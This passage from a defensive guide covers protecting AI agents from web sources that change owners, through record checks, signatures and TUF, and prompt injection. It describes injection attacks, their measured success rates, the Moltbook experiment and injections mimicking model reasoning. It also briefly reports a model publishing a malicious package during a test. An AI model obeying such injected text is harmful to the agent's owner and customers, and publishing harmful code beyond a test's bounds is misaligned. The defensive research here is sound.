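Requiring two signs of a new owner helps greatly if the signs have different causes. A move to another hosting company can change the server address, name servers and certificate on the same day, so those three changes together may be little stronger evidence than one of them alone. A new country in the registration record and a new language on the page are a better pair, because a hosting move would normally cause neither.

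But the owner then catches 3.2 of the five changes on average instead of four. For most sources this isn't worth it, since 53.5 alarms a year is only about one a week, which a person can review. The owner can use the second signal to decide which alarms to review first. For a source whose instructions the agent follows, a single alarm should be enough to quarantine the content, which means keeping it from the agent until a person or a separate check has cleared it.

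Some signals don't need a second one to confirm them. A new creation date almost always means that someone registered the domain name again, so it produces very few false alarms, although that person may have been the original owner.

The 10% false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole year. If a daily check flagged 10% of unchanged sources every day, the agent's owner would get about 18,000 false alarms a year and would soon stop looking at them.

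### Keeping the check outside the model

If an agent reads a page before it looks up the records and decides whether to still trust it, any hostile text is already in the agent's context when it decides. The text could include a plausible explanation for the new owner or an instruction to skip the check. Antipov reports that AIR, which studied lapsed domains in search results, recommends checking web data before it enters the agent's context.

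Ordinary software should therefore make the comparison. It can determine that 2027 is later than 2019 whatever the page contains. It should run before the agent starts, under a separate account, and be able to withhold a source on its own. The agent should not be able to edit the saved values or the alarm settings, because one bad session could otherwise make the new owner's details the baseline for later checks.

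A language model can still help with questions that simple rules handle badly, such as whether a rewritten page has the same purpose as before. It should run in a separate session without tools or access to the agent's memory, and the software should accept only one of a few fixed answers, such as "same", "different" or "unsure". Hostile text could still mislead the model, so an answer of "same" should never cancel an alarm based on the registration record.

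For each web source, the shop's program would save the creation date, both expiry dates, the domain status, registrar, country, name servers, hosting company and usual certificate issuer, along with the last accepted copy of the page. Only a person should update these values, after confirming the change with the trusted party. If the program updated them automatically after every alarm, it would raise one alarm on the night a stranger took over and accept the stranger's site from the next night on.

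## Asking the source to prove it is the same publisher

Public records can suggest that a source has a new owner, but someone still has to interpret them. The agent's owner can also check the content itself instead of relying on the address. Before the agent reads the content, ordinary software checks it against something the agent's owner saved earlier, which may be a fingerprint of the approved version, the publisher's key, or the correct reply to a test query.

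### Fingerprints for content that should stay the same

A fingerprint is a short string that software computes from a file with a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The agent's owner reviews a file once, saves its fingerprint, and has the software reject any later copy that does not match. This strict form of pinning works equally well against expiry, a sale and a stolen login, because the check does not depend on who controls the address.

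Fingerprints work well for skills, software packages and instruction pages. The online shop could pin its spreadsheet skill, but it would also have to pin the setup page the skill links to. A fingerprint of the skill alone would not have caught the swapped page in AIR's experiment.

Pinning a version number gives weaker protection than saving the file's fingerprint. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends using a specific version instead of the latest one, so that a compromised update does not spread automatically. But whoever controls the download address may be able to put a different file under the same version number, so the agent's owner should save the fingerprint as well.

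Every legitimate update also fails the fingerprint check. Someone has to review the new file and save its fingerprint before the agent gets any security fixes in it. Fingerprints saved in advance are useless for a price list that changes every night.

### Signatures for content that should change

To sign a feed, a publisher creates a matching pair of keys, one secret and one public, and uses the secret key to produce a signature for each file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the secret key and that the file has not changed since. Buying the domain does not give a new registrant the previous owner's secret key.

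Suppose the shop's wholesaler agrees to sign its price feed some weeks before it forgets to renew its domain.

1. On 10 January 2027, the wholesaler creates the keys on an office computer and sends the public key to the shop. The shop's owner telephones the wholesaler, using the number on an old invoice, to confirm the key. The owner saves it where the agent cannot edit it.
2. On 11 January, the wholesaler publishes its first signed price file. The file contains a serial number, 1, and an expiry date three days later. The signature covers both, along with the prices.
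3. That night, the shop's software checks the signature against the saved key. It also checks that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted and that the file has not expired. The file passes, and the agent receives the prices.
4. On 7 April, the registrar takes the wholesaler's site offline. The last file, number 86, dates from the day before and expires on 9 April. The software reports the missing feed and stops using the old prices on that date.
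5. On 20 May, a stranger registers the domain and puts up a new price file. It has either no signature or one made with the stranger's own key, so it fails the check. An exact copy of file 86 would still have a valid signature, but the software would reject it because it has expired.
6. The software keeps the file from the agent and alerts the shop's owner, who telephones the wholesaler.

The software must not download the public key from the site at each visit, since the stranger could then replace it with their own. It must also reject unsigned files from a publisher that has started to sign. The wholesaler should keep the secret key off the web server, where an intruder could steal it while changing the prices.

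The first key needs a separate check because there is no earlier key to compare it with. If the domain already had a new owner by January, the shop might have saved the new owner's key and gone on accepting the new owner's files.

### Replacing a key

Publishers sometimes lose their keys, and thieves sometimes steal them. If the shop never accepted a new key, it could no longer confirm a publisher's identity this way after a single loss. But if it accepted any new key announced on the website, a new registrant could announce one and pass as the original publisher.

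The Update Framework (TUF), a 2009 design for secure software updates, includes a safe way to replace keys. It divides signing among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for each role | Lets the publisher replace keys |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each file | Exposes an altered file |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets lists | Prevents a mixture of old and new lists |
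| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Shows that the information is recent |

The publisher keeps the root keys offline. The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it often, but someone who steals only that key cannot approve a new file.

Each role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent. If signing takes any two of three keys, the chance that a thief can sign falls from 5% with a single key to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The publisher can also lose one of the three and still sign. These benefits largely disappear if all three keys are kept in the same place.

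The publisher replaces root keys by issuing a new root file signed with both old and new keys. For example, if version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, the version 2 file needs at least two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own. A program that has missed several changes downloads every version in order and checks each against the one before. A new registrant cannot produce a valid next version without enough of the old keys.

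TUF handles old content much as the shop does. Programs reject a version number lower than the one they already have, and they stop trusting information after its expiry date. Without an expiry date, someone who controlled the server could keep supplying an old list and hide the existence of a newer one.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* compares the repeated signing to heartbeats and calls it the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". That threat seems less narrow for a lapsed domain, because a new registrant may be able to find old signed files in a public archive and needs no key to republish them.

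Under TUF, an address determines only where a program downloads files. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, which applies TUF to an open-source project's software, states that the choice of download site does not change what the program trusts. If one of a publisher's domains lapses, the new registrant can withhold updates from programs that use it but cannot forge updates.

TUF depends on the first root keys reaching the user by a trustworthy route. If an attacker gets enough root keys to sign a new root file, the publisher has to replace the keys through a channel outside TUF, and the specification advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over affected machines.

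The full system is probably too much work for a small wholesaler. It could more simply give the shop two public keys at the start, one for daily files and one only for approving replacement keys, and keep the secret key that matches the second one in a safe.

### An identity with a verifiable history

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that software can look up to find the public keys of a person or organisation. One kind, did:web, points to a file on a domain. It offers little protection once the domain has a new owner, who can replace the file and the keys in it.

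The newer did:webvh, short for "DID Web + Verifiable History", adds a signed record of every change. *The did:webvh DID Method*, by Curran, Jordan and colleagues, specifies an identifier that contains a fingerprint and a domain name, in the form did:webvh:FINGERPRINT:example.com. The fingerprint comes from the first entry in a log that the publisher keeps on its website. Every later entry has a signature and a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it.

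Suppose the shop saves the wholesaler's identifier, and the wholesaler then loses the domain. If the new registrant starts a new log, the fingerprint of its first entry will not match the one in the saved identifier. The registrant could publish a copy of the old log, which would pass this check, but could not add a new key to it without a key the log already authorises.

A publisher can also commit to the keys it will use next by including their fingerprints in the current log entry. Someone who steals only the current key then cannot replace it with one of their own. The publisher can also appoint witnesses, outside parties who must approve each change. Separate services called watchers can keep copies of the log and detect whether someone rewrites it.

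The identifier can move to a new domain and keep its history if the publisher allowed this in the first log entry. Curran and colleagues prefer a redirect from the old address to the new one, but the wholesaler could not set one up after losing the domain. The shop would have to learn the new address from a watcher or by telephone. It could then check that the log at that address continued the one it knew.

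A new registrant could still publish a copy of the log without the latest entries, so the shop's software should store the newest entry it has received. The wholesaler would also have to sign its price files with a key listed in the current record, because the log protects only the identity and its keys.

The software is fairly new. DIF, the foundation that developed the method, announced version 1.0 with three complete implementations. In a later draft, Curran and colleagues report that all four implementations they reviewed had at least one weakness that could let a malicious identifier send the checking software to the wrong network address.

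*AIP* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents. Its domain-based identities use a signed document that lists the agent's public keys and has an expiry date. The signature is meant to reveal tampering even if someone compromises the domain. That seems to work only if the reader has already saved the old key, since an intruder could otherwise publish a new document signed with a new key. *AIP* also has identifiers that are the public key itself, which avoids this problem, but it recommends them for short-lived agents.

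### The known-answer test

A known-answer test is a query whose correct reply is fixed in advance. It needs no keys, and email administrators have long used it to check blocklists, which are public lists of internet addresses that send spam.

When a message arrives, a mail server can look up the sender's address on a blocklist through the domain name system. Many servers treat any positive reply as a listing, while a "no such name" reply means that the address is not on the list. If the blocklist's domain lapses, these servers may treat every sender as a spammer, because parked domains often give the same positive reply to every lookup.

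For testing, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (RFC 5782; Levine, 2010) requires every list of IPv4 addresses to include 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1. Both addresses refer to the user's own machine, so the test does not affect any outside sender.

| Reply for 127.0.0.2 | Reply for 127.0.0.1 | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Not listed | The list is working |
| Not listed | Not listed | The list is empty or has shut down |
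| Listed | Listed | The domain gives a positive reply to everything |
| Not listed | Listed | The list is faulty |

Levine recommends that mail servers repeat the test periodically and stop using any list that fails, because someone has already re-registered an abandoned blocklist's domain and set it to answer every query.

The same thing happened to a blocklist called SpamCannibal. It stopped answering queries in the summer of 2017, which was easy to miss because mail servers just found no senders on it. Grooten (2018) reports in *Expired domain led to SpamCannibal's blacklist eating the whole world* that the domain expired on 30 May 2018 and began pointing to a parking site. Every lookup then returned a positive reply, so any mail filter that still used the list would treat all senders as listed.

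The Register's *SpamCannibal blacklist service reanimated by squatters, claims every IP address is spammy* (2018) attributed the change to "miscreants", while Grooten thought the parking site was not necessarily malicious. The effect on mail was the same either way. Grooten believed few organisations still used the list, and its operator later recovered the domain. Regular tests would have exposed the shutdown in 2017, when 127.0.0.2 stopped appearing on the list, and the takeover in 2018, when 127.0.0.1 appeared.

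Software other than mail servers also used the list. Baxter reported in *spamcannibal blocklist is defunct, probably shouldn't be used on signup* that the bug tracker of the video software FFmpeg had required extra human checks, apparently because it was still using SpamCannibal. Baxter found that squatters controlled the blocklist's site and that there was no way to get an address removed.

Some blocklist operators have caused the same problem on purpose by listing the whole internet to force users to stop querying a closed service. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes this practice and tells operators to give at least a month's warning instead and to keep the domain registered indefinitely.

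The shop could use a similar test. The wholesaler could add a fictitious product with a fixed price of 123.45 to its feed and promise never to use a particular product code. If the fictitious product were missing or the forbidden code appeared, the shop's software would not use the feed. For the exchange-rate page, the owner could have the software look up a past date whose rate is known and a future date that should have no rate yet.

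These tests catch empty files, parking pages and careless replacements, but not a deliberate imitator, who can copy the old feed, including its test entries, and change only the real prices.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact content, but not whether that person is the one the agent's owner originally trusted. When a company is sold, the keys usually go with it. If the original operators of polyfill.io had signed its script, the buyer might well have acquired the key along with the domain and the GitHub account. A formal key replacement would not help either, since the seller could use the old keys to approve the buyer's new ones.

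Theft of the signing key has a similar effect. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) acknowledges that even its combination of signing and automated proofs is still vulnerable if someone compromises the key holder. A dishonest employee could also sign a harmful skill, although the signed list of what the skill may do would then be useful evidence.

Content can also be harmful when its signature and publisher are both genuine. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) examines agent cards, the files in which AI agents advertise their abilities to other agents. Of the 310 valid cards found on the public internet, human reviewers judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for other agents to make the advertised agent their top recommendation for certain tasks. A signature would have confirmed the origin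 of that text without making it safer to follow.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested language models as a separate check on the cards' contents. The most accurate of nine models caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Some other models flagged nearly half of the harmless cards.

Most pages and feeds have no signature an agent could check. Signing is uncommon even among programmers, who have had convenient signing tools for years. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to software projects) and found signatures on 17.59%. The share for ordinary web pages is probably far lower.

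### Signing and domain checks for agents in late 2026

By late 2026, agent systems had formats for signatures but generally did not require them. The clearest example is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 to let agents find and use one another. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* described its adoption that spring as early but accelerating. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found their 310 agent cards by checking 36.1 million domains, about one card per 116,000. Their search may have missed cards on subdomains and in private directories.

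The signature is not one of the eight required fields in an A2A card. Google Cloud's card format also includes a signature field, but publishers may not fill it in. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the protocol recommends that programs verify a signature when a card has one.

That rule does not protect against a new registrant, who can publish a card without a signature. The agent's owner needs a stricter rule for any publisher that has signed before. The software should save the publisher's key and treat a missing signature as a failure.

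*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a registry that would make applicants prove control of a domain before it lists their agents. Other agents could then consult certificates and public logs before connecting. Like a web certificate, the domain check proves only current control of the domain, so a registry would also need a saved key to notice a new owner.

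*OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes another system, which stores the proof of who controls an identity separately from the publisher's description and the registry's verification. This would help an agent's owner see which facts someone had checked. The paper also warns that a successful connection to a service through MCP shows only that the service completed one exchange.

Buyers of security tools were still relying partly on indirect evidence about MCP servers. SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026) reports that many servers offer only a web address and their own descriptions of their tools to inspect. Manifold Security, which sells a product based on its scores, grades a server's origin by signs such as its authors' history and the age of its code. An established project can score well on these signs even after it changes owners.

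Skill stores appear to have been at an earlier stage in early 2026. *SoK* recommended author signatures in February 2026. A month later, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work. An agent's owner can save fingerprints of installed skills without waiting for the stores, but depends on publishers being willing to sign live sources.

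## Testing whether the agent would obey a hostile source

Checking registration records and signatures cannot detect every change of control, so text from a hostile new owner will sometimes reach the agent. The harm depends largely on whether the model treats that text as content to process or as instructions to follow. The agent's owner can test this before any source changes ownership.

### Why a model acts on text it was only meant to read

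The agent's software labels each part of the text the model receives by role, to separate instructions from data. The system label marks the setup, the user label marks a person's requests, and the tool label marks whatever a tool returns, such as a fetched page. Developers train the model to obey system and user text and to use tool text only as information.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined whether models track these labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

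Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and labeled the users' words as tool text, as if they had come from a web page. A model that relied on the label would have registered them as tool text. In the four models tested, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the words were user text, and at most 20% that they were tool text. The models evidently identified the speaker mainly by how the text sounded, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. A page can therefore gain some of the user's authority by resembling a user's request.

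The confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey a hostile command. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. The association is strong, but the surrounding text may also have influenced the model in ways the probe does not measure. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

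The researchers also found that text registered less strongly as system text the later it came in the stream, even when they inserted new system labels. A warning about outside content may therefore work less well at the end of an owner's long setup than near the beginning.

### When the owner has told the agent to obey

An agent with a standing instruction to follow a source, such as Moltbook's heartbeat file, will obey a new publisher by design, even if its model resists every injection. The instruction therefore determines what the owner needs to find out.

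| What the owner has told the agent | What a hostile publisher needs | What the owner should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the price feed and update the shop's prices | False prices, or text that the model mistakes for an order | How often the model obeys text in the feed, and whether anything stops an absurd price |
| Read the task document and do what it says | A plausible order | What the agent can do with its current permissions |
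| Read the payment documentation and install the recommended update | A plausible recommendation | What the agent can install and run |

In the last two rows, the model may still refuse an instruction because it is plainly harmful. That helps if a stranger tells the agent to steal passwords, but not if the stranger edits the online shop's task document to cut every price by 60% for the weekend. The shop's owner might want a sale, so the agent has little reason to refuse.

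A model can also get better at resisting prompt injection while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The owner of an agent with standing instructions should therefore check both results.

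### The Moltbook experiment

*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, from Zenity Labs at Zenity, the security company behind AgentFlayer, describes the largest public experiment on live agents. In early 2026, Zenity's researchers posted messages on Moltbook with a link to a website they controlled. The site only recorded each visitor's internet address. In less than a week it received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

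The number of agents is less certain than the number of visits, because one agent can use several internet addresses and several agents can share one. Zenity Labs describes the result once as more than 1,000 agents and elsewhere as hundreds. It also treats every recorded visit as an agent's, though a person or an automatic link checker could have opened some of the links.

The experiment gives no success rate either, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them. Opening a link is also a much smaller step than sending out data or running a command, and many of these agents may have treated it as ordinary reading. The experiment shows that a stranger's post can get many agents to open an outside page, but not how many would have obeyed a harmful order there.

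A new owner of the site would have had a much easier task than Zenity's researchers, who were ordinary members competing with heavy cryptocurrency spam. Their posts stayed among the newest for only about five to ten minutes. They used several accounts and voted for their own posts to get more attention. Whoever controls the site can show text to every agent at its next visit, and can put that text in the instruction file instead of a post.

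The researchers also tested their posts privately. They saved copies of the feed, replaced one post in each, and had their own agents read the copies from a separate server. These agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus models, largely ignored simple injection attempts.

### How common such text is on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

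More than half of the original 27,860 matches were harmless, often because they came from tutorials or news articles about injection. The search could find only wording that the researchers had anticipated, so it would have missed most disguised or non-English text, and any page that showed its instructions only to AI agents. The total is therefore a lower bound. Many of the search phrases were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task, which helps explain why 99% of the injections were too.

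The researchers used two more search services to bring the total to 15,387 injections, and sorted them by apparent aim. An injection can appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
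| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the model's setup | 13 |

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users' comments. Many operators were apparently trying to keep their pages out of AI systems or to expose automated visitors. A smaller number had more dangerous aims, and in 157 cases the text was meant to trigger commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases.

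About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page, and roughly half were in HTTP headers, so an agent's owner who checks a page in a browser will usually miss them.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two company investigations. In one, Google scanned archived blogs, forums and other static pages and found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, attempts to manipulate search results, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the number of cases, this percentage can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter one.

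The security company Forcepoint found two pages designed to make agents send money, one through PayPal and the other through a Stripe donation link. A third page seemed to be a test of which AI systems were vulnerable. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and suspected shared tools. Khodayari and colleagues also mention a report by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, on disguised injections and injections that a page generated while it was running. That report does not estimate how common they are.

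None of this work identifies an injection that appeared because a site had changed owners. Khodayari and colleagues classify text by who placed it, so they would count both the original owner and a new registrant as the site's operator. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection, so a takeover within the past year cannot explain those. The other pages may have changed for many reasons. AIR's benchmark doesn't show how often such cases occur either.

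### How often models obeyed what was on the pages

Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML, which contains clues that some text is hidden. Small models obeyed 8% of the plain-text injections. Many agents convert pages to plain text to save money, and owners often choose small models for routine scheduled tasks, so small models reading plain text may be common.

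HTML is only a partial solution. The models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of the HTML runs, mostly because the pages were too long for them, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish the task.

In six runs, a model recognised the injected instruction and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in the agent's report does not prove that the agent ignored the instruction. The experiment tested only summaries, and its models could not send messages or change files, so it does not measure how often a complete agent would cause harm.

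### Resistance figures from 2026

Companies now publish the results of injection tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets and whether the company has turned on extra safeguards around the model.

| Model | Task | Attempts and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface | One attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
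| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Using a browser | Share of attempts, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Using a browser | Share of attempts, safeguards on | 0.5% |
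| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer) | Using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average across tests | 3.77% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and the browser figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards. The coding result for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), and both results for Opus 5 come from The Decoder. The GPT-5.6 figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

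The companies used different attacks and counted success differently, so the rows do not form a ranking. A company can report the share of all attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each of 20. The success rate is 2% per attempt but 20% per scenario. VentureBeat points out that the count by scenario is the harder test. It is also closer to how an unattended agent works, since the agent returns to the same source repeatedly.

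The improvement over the year is still substantial. On Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which predates Opus 5.5, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a marked gain for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

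Older models were less consistent. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a public leaderboard, shows attack success rates in May from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the listed models now have successors, but an agent set up in the spring and left alone may still be using one of the older models.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. It failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks, the relevant kind for a monitored source. TechRepublic notes that these rates apply to OpenAI's test attacks and don't measure the chance of a break-in at a real company.

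An owner should check whether the safeguards behind a good result apply to their own agent. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune when it runs in Anthropic's own software. The same model in OpenClaw may lack some of that protection, and the Opus 4.8 figures show how much difference that protection can make. The owner should also look up the newest card for the exact model in use. Fable 5.2's card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection.

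### What adaptive testing did to earlier defences

A fixed test uses attacks prepared in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees what fails and tries something else. Anthropic, for example, has tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of earlier defences in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded at rates approaching 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. They attribute the gap to how models resist attacks. A model can recognise that a command came from a web page and ignore it however it is phrased, or it can recognise an attack that is familiar from its training. A model that relies on recognising familiar attacks will do well on a published test but may fail when the wording changes.

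Their own experiment supports this. They gave an agent a page to summarise and measured how often text on the page could make it upload a private file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on the weakest. When the researchers added text that resembled the model's own reasoning, keeping the task and the forbidden action the same, the rates rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

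Those models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, are now old, and companies have probably trained newer ones against this attack. The drop in published rates during 2026 could reflect better recognition of where text comes from, wider knowledge of attacks, or stronger outside safeguards. An owner can't tell from the score alone which of these explains the drop. A test against known attacks, like the one VentureBeat describes in OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5, is weaker evidence than an adaptive test with the same result. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

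### How a small chance grows with repeated visits

A success rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but an agent may read a hostile page many times before anyone notices. If each reading has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that the agent resists once, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that it resists all *n* times. An agent that polls every 30 minutes reads the page 48 times a day, 336 times a week and 1,440 times in 30 days.

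| Chance per reading | After one day | After one week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 29% | 76% |
| 1% | 38% | 97% | Almost 100% |

When *p* is 0.1%, an agent that reads the page once a night has a 3% chance of obeying within 30 days, compared with 76% for the half-hourly agent. Polling less often therefore reduces the risk, as does finding the change sooner. If a standing instruction tells the agent to follow the page, *p* is close to 100% for any plausible order, so the agent will almost certainly obey on the first reading.

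The formula can be badly wrong when the page stays the same. A model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, because the wording and most of the context have not changed. Suppose one hostile text in 100 succeeds in 10% of readings and the other 99 never do. The average rate is 0.1% per reading, as in the middle row of the table, so the formula would give 76% after a month. But if the page carries one of these texts, chosen at random, there is only a 1% chance that it will ever succeed, and almost all of that risk arises on the first day.

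The results for Opus 4.6 show the same effect in a real test. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts a success rate of 86% after ten independent attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200, evidently because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while others were easy.

An attacker may also choose wording already known to work on a particular model. A benchmark's average attack success rate then underestimates the risk, and every agent that uses that model may fail in the same way. If the attacker changes the text between visits, each visit also becomes more like a new attempt.

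The model may read an entry fewer times than the agent polls the feed, because many feed programs skip entries they have already handled. An unchanged entry may reach the model only once, so the agent's owner should count how often the text enters the model's context. The table is best used to compare polling schedules and detection times, not to predict the date of a failure.

### Running the test in an isolated copy

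An owner should never run these tests on the working agent or on somebody else's website. The malicious package that Claude published during a test, in Sophos's account, reached strangers' systems. The following procedure keeps it contained:

1. Copy the agent with the same model version, setup, skills and page format. Replace its accounts, passwords and customer records with fictitious ones.
2. Block all connections from the test machine except those to the model and to local stand-ins for the agent's tools. If the provider's own search or fetching tools are available to the model, switch them off.
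3. Save copies of the real sources and have the agent read them from a local server, as Zenity's researchers did with the Moltbook feed.
4. Run the agent on the unchanged copies first, to confirm that it still does its normal work.
5. Add cases from a published benchmark. Khodayari and colleagues list AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP among those designed for agents. The forbidden action should be something harmless that the owner can detect, such as a request to a particular local address.
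6. Repeat each case many times, and record the attempts and scenarios separately. Test with safeguards on and, if possible, off.
7. Judge the result from the log of tool calls, not from the agent's own report.

For the online shop, the owner would put test cases into saved copies of the price feed, a customer's email and a search result. The task document needs a different test because the agent is supposed to obey it. The owner could add an unwanted but ordinary instruction, such as to apply a large discount, and see how far the agent gets before anything stops it. If nothing does, the setup needs to change.

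Even if *N* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one run, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Repeating 40 test cases 75 times gives 3,000 runs but only 40 different texts, so it gives little assurance about how the agent would respond to any other text.

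Even 3,000 different cases would cover only the attacks that the benchmark's designers thought of. The model may have learned some of them in training, or may behave more carefully because it recognises a test. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same is true of this benchmark.

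Passing this test also doesn't mean the agent would catch false information. If a new registrant changes a price from 40 to 4 without adding instructions, an agent that resists injection can still sell the product at a loss. The agent's owner has to test price limits and similar checks separately.

The result applies only to the configuration tested. A new model version, skill, tool or page format requires another test, as does a large change in the agent's memory. Some providers move customers to a newer model automatically, so the agent's owner should record the exact model version with every result and compare it with the one the live agent is using.

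## Limiting what any source can make the agent do

An agent whose model scores well in tests is less likely to obey a hostile page, but if the agent runs for months, its tools, permissions and spending rules also need to limit the damage when the model does fail.

### Whether it matters who owns the source

If an agent could do no harm with anything it read, nobody would need to check who wrote it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to assume that whatever an agent retrieves is untrusted. On this view, watching domain registrations does little to protect a well-built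 agent, and even the original publisher could endanger a badly built one.

An agent can ignore every instruction on a page and still act on a false price, date or alert. Jeong and Xing (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested a related attack, in which false data imitates details that the agent trusts, such as a record's identifier or origin. The attack made agents take unintended actions without any injected instruction. A false price in a price feed doesn't need to imitate anything, because the agent already takes prices from that feed.

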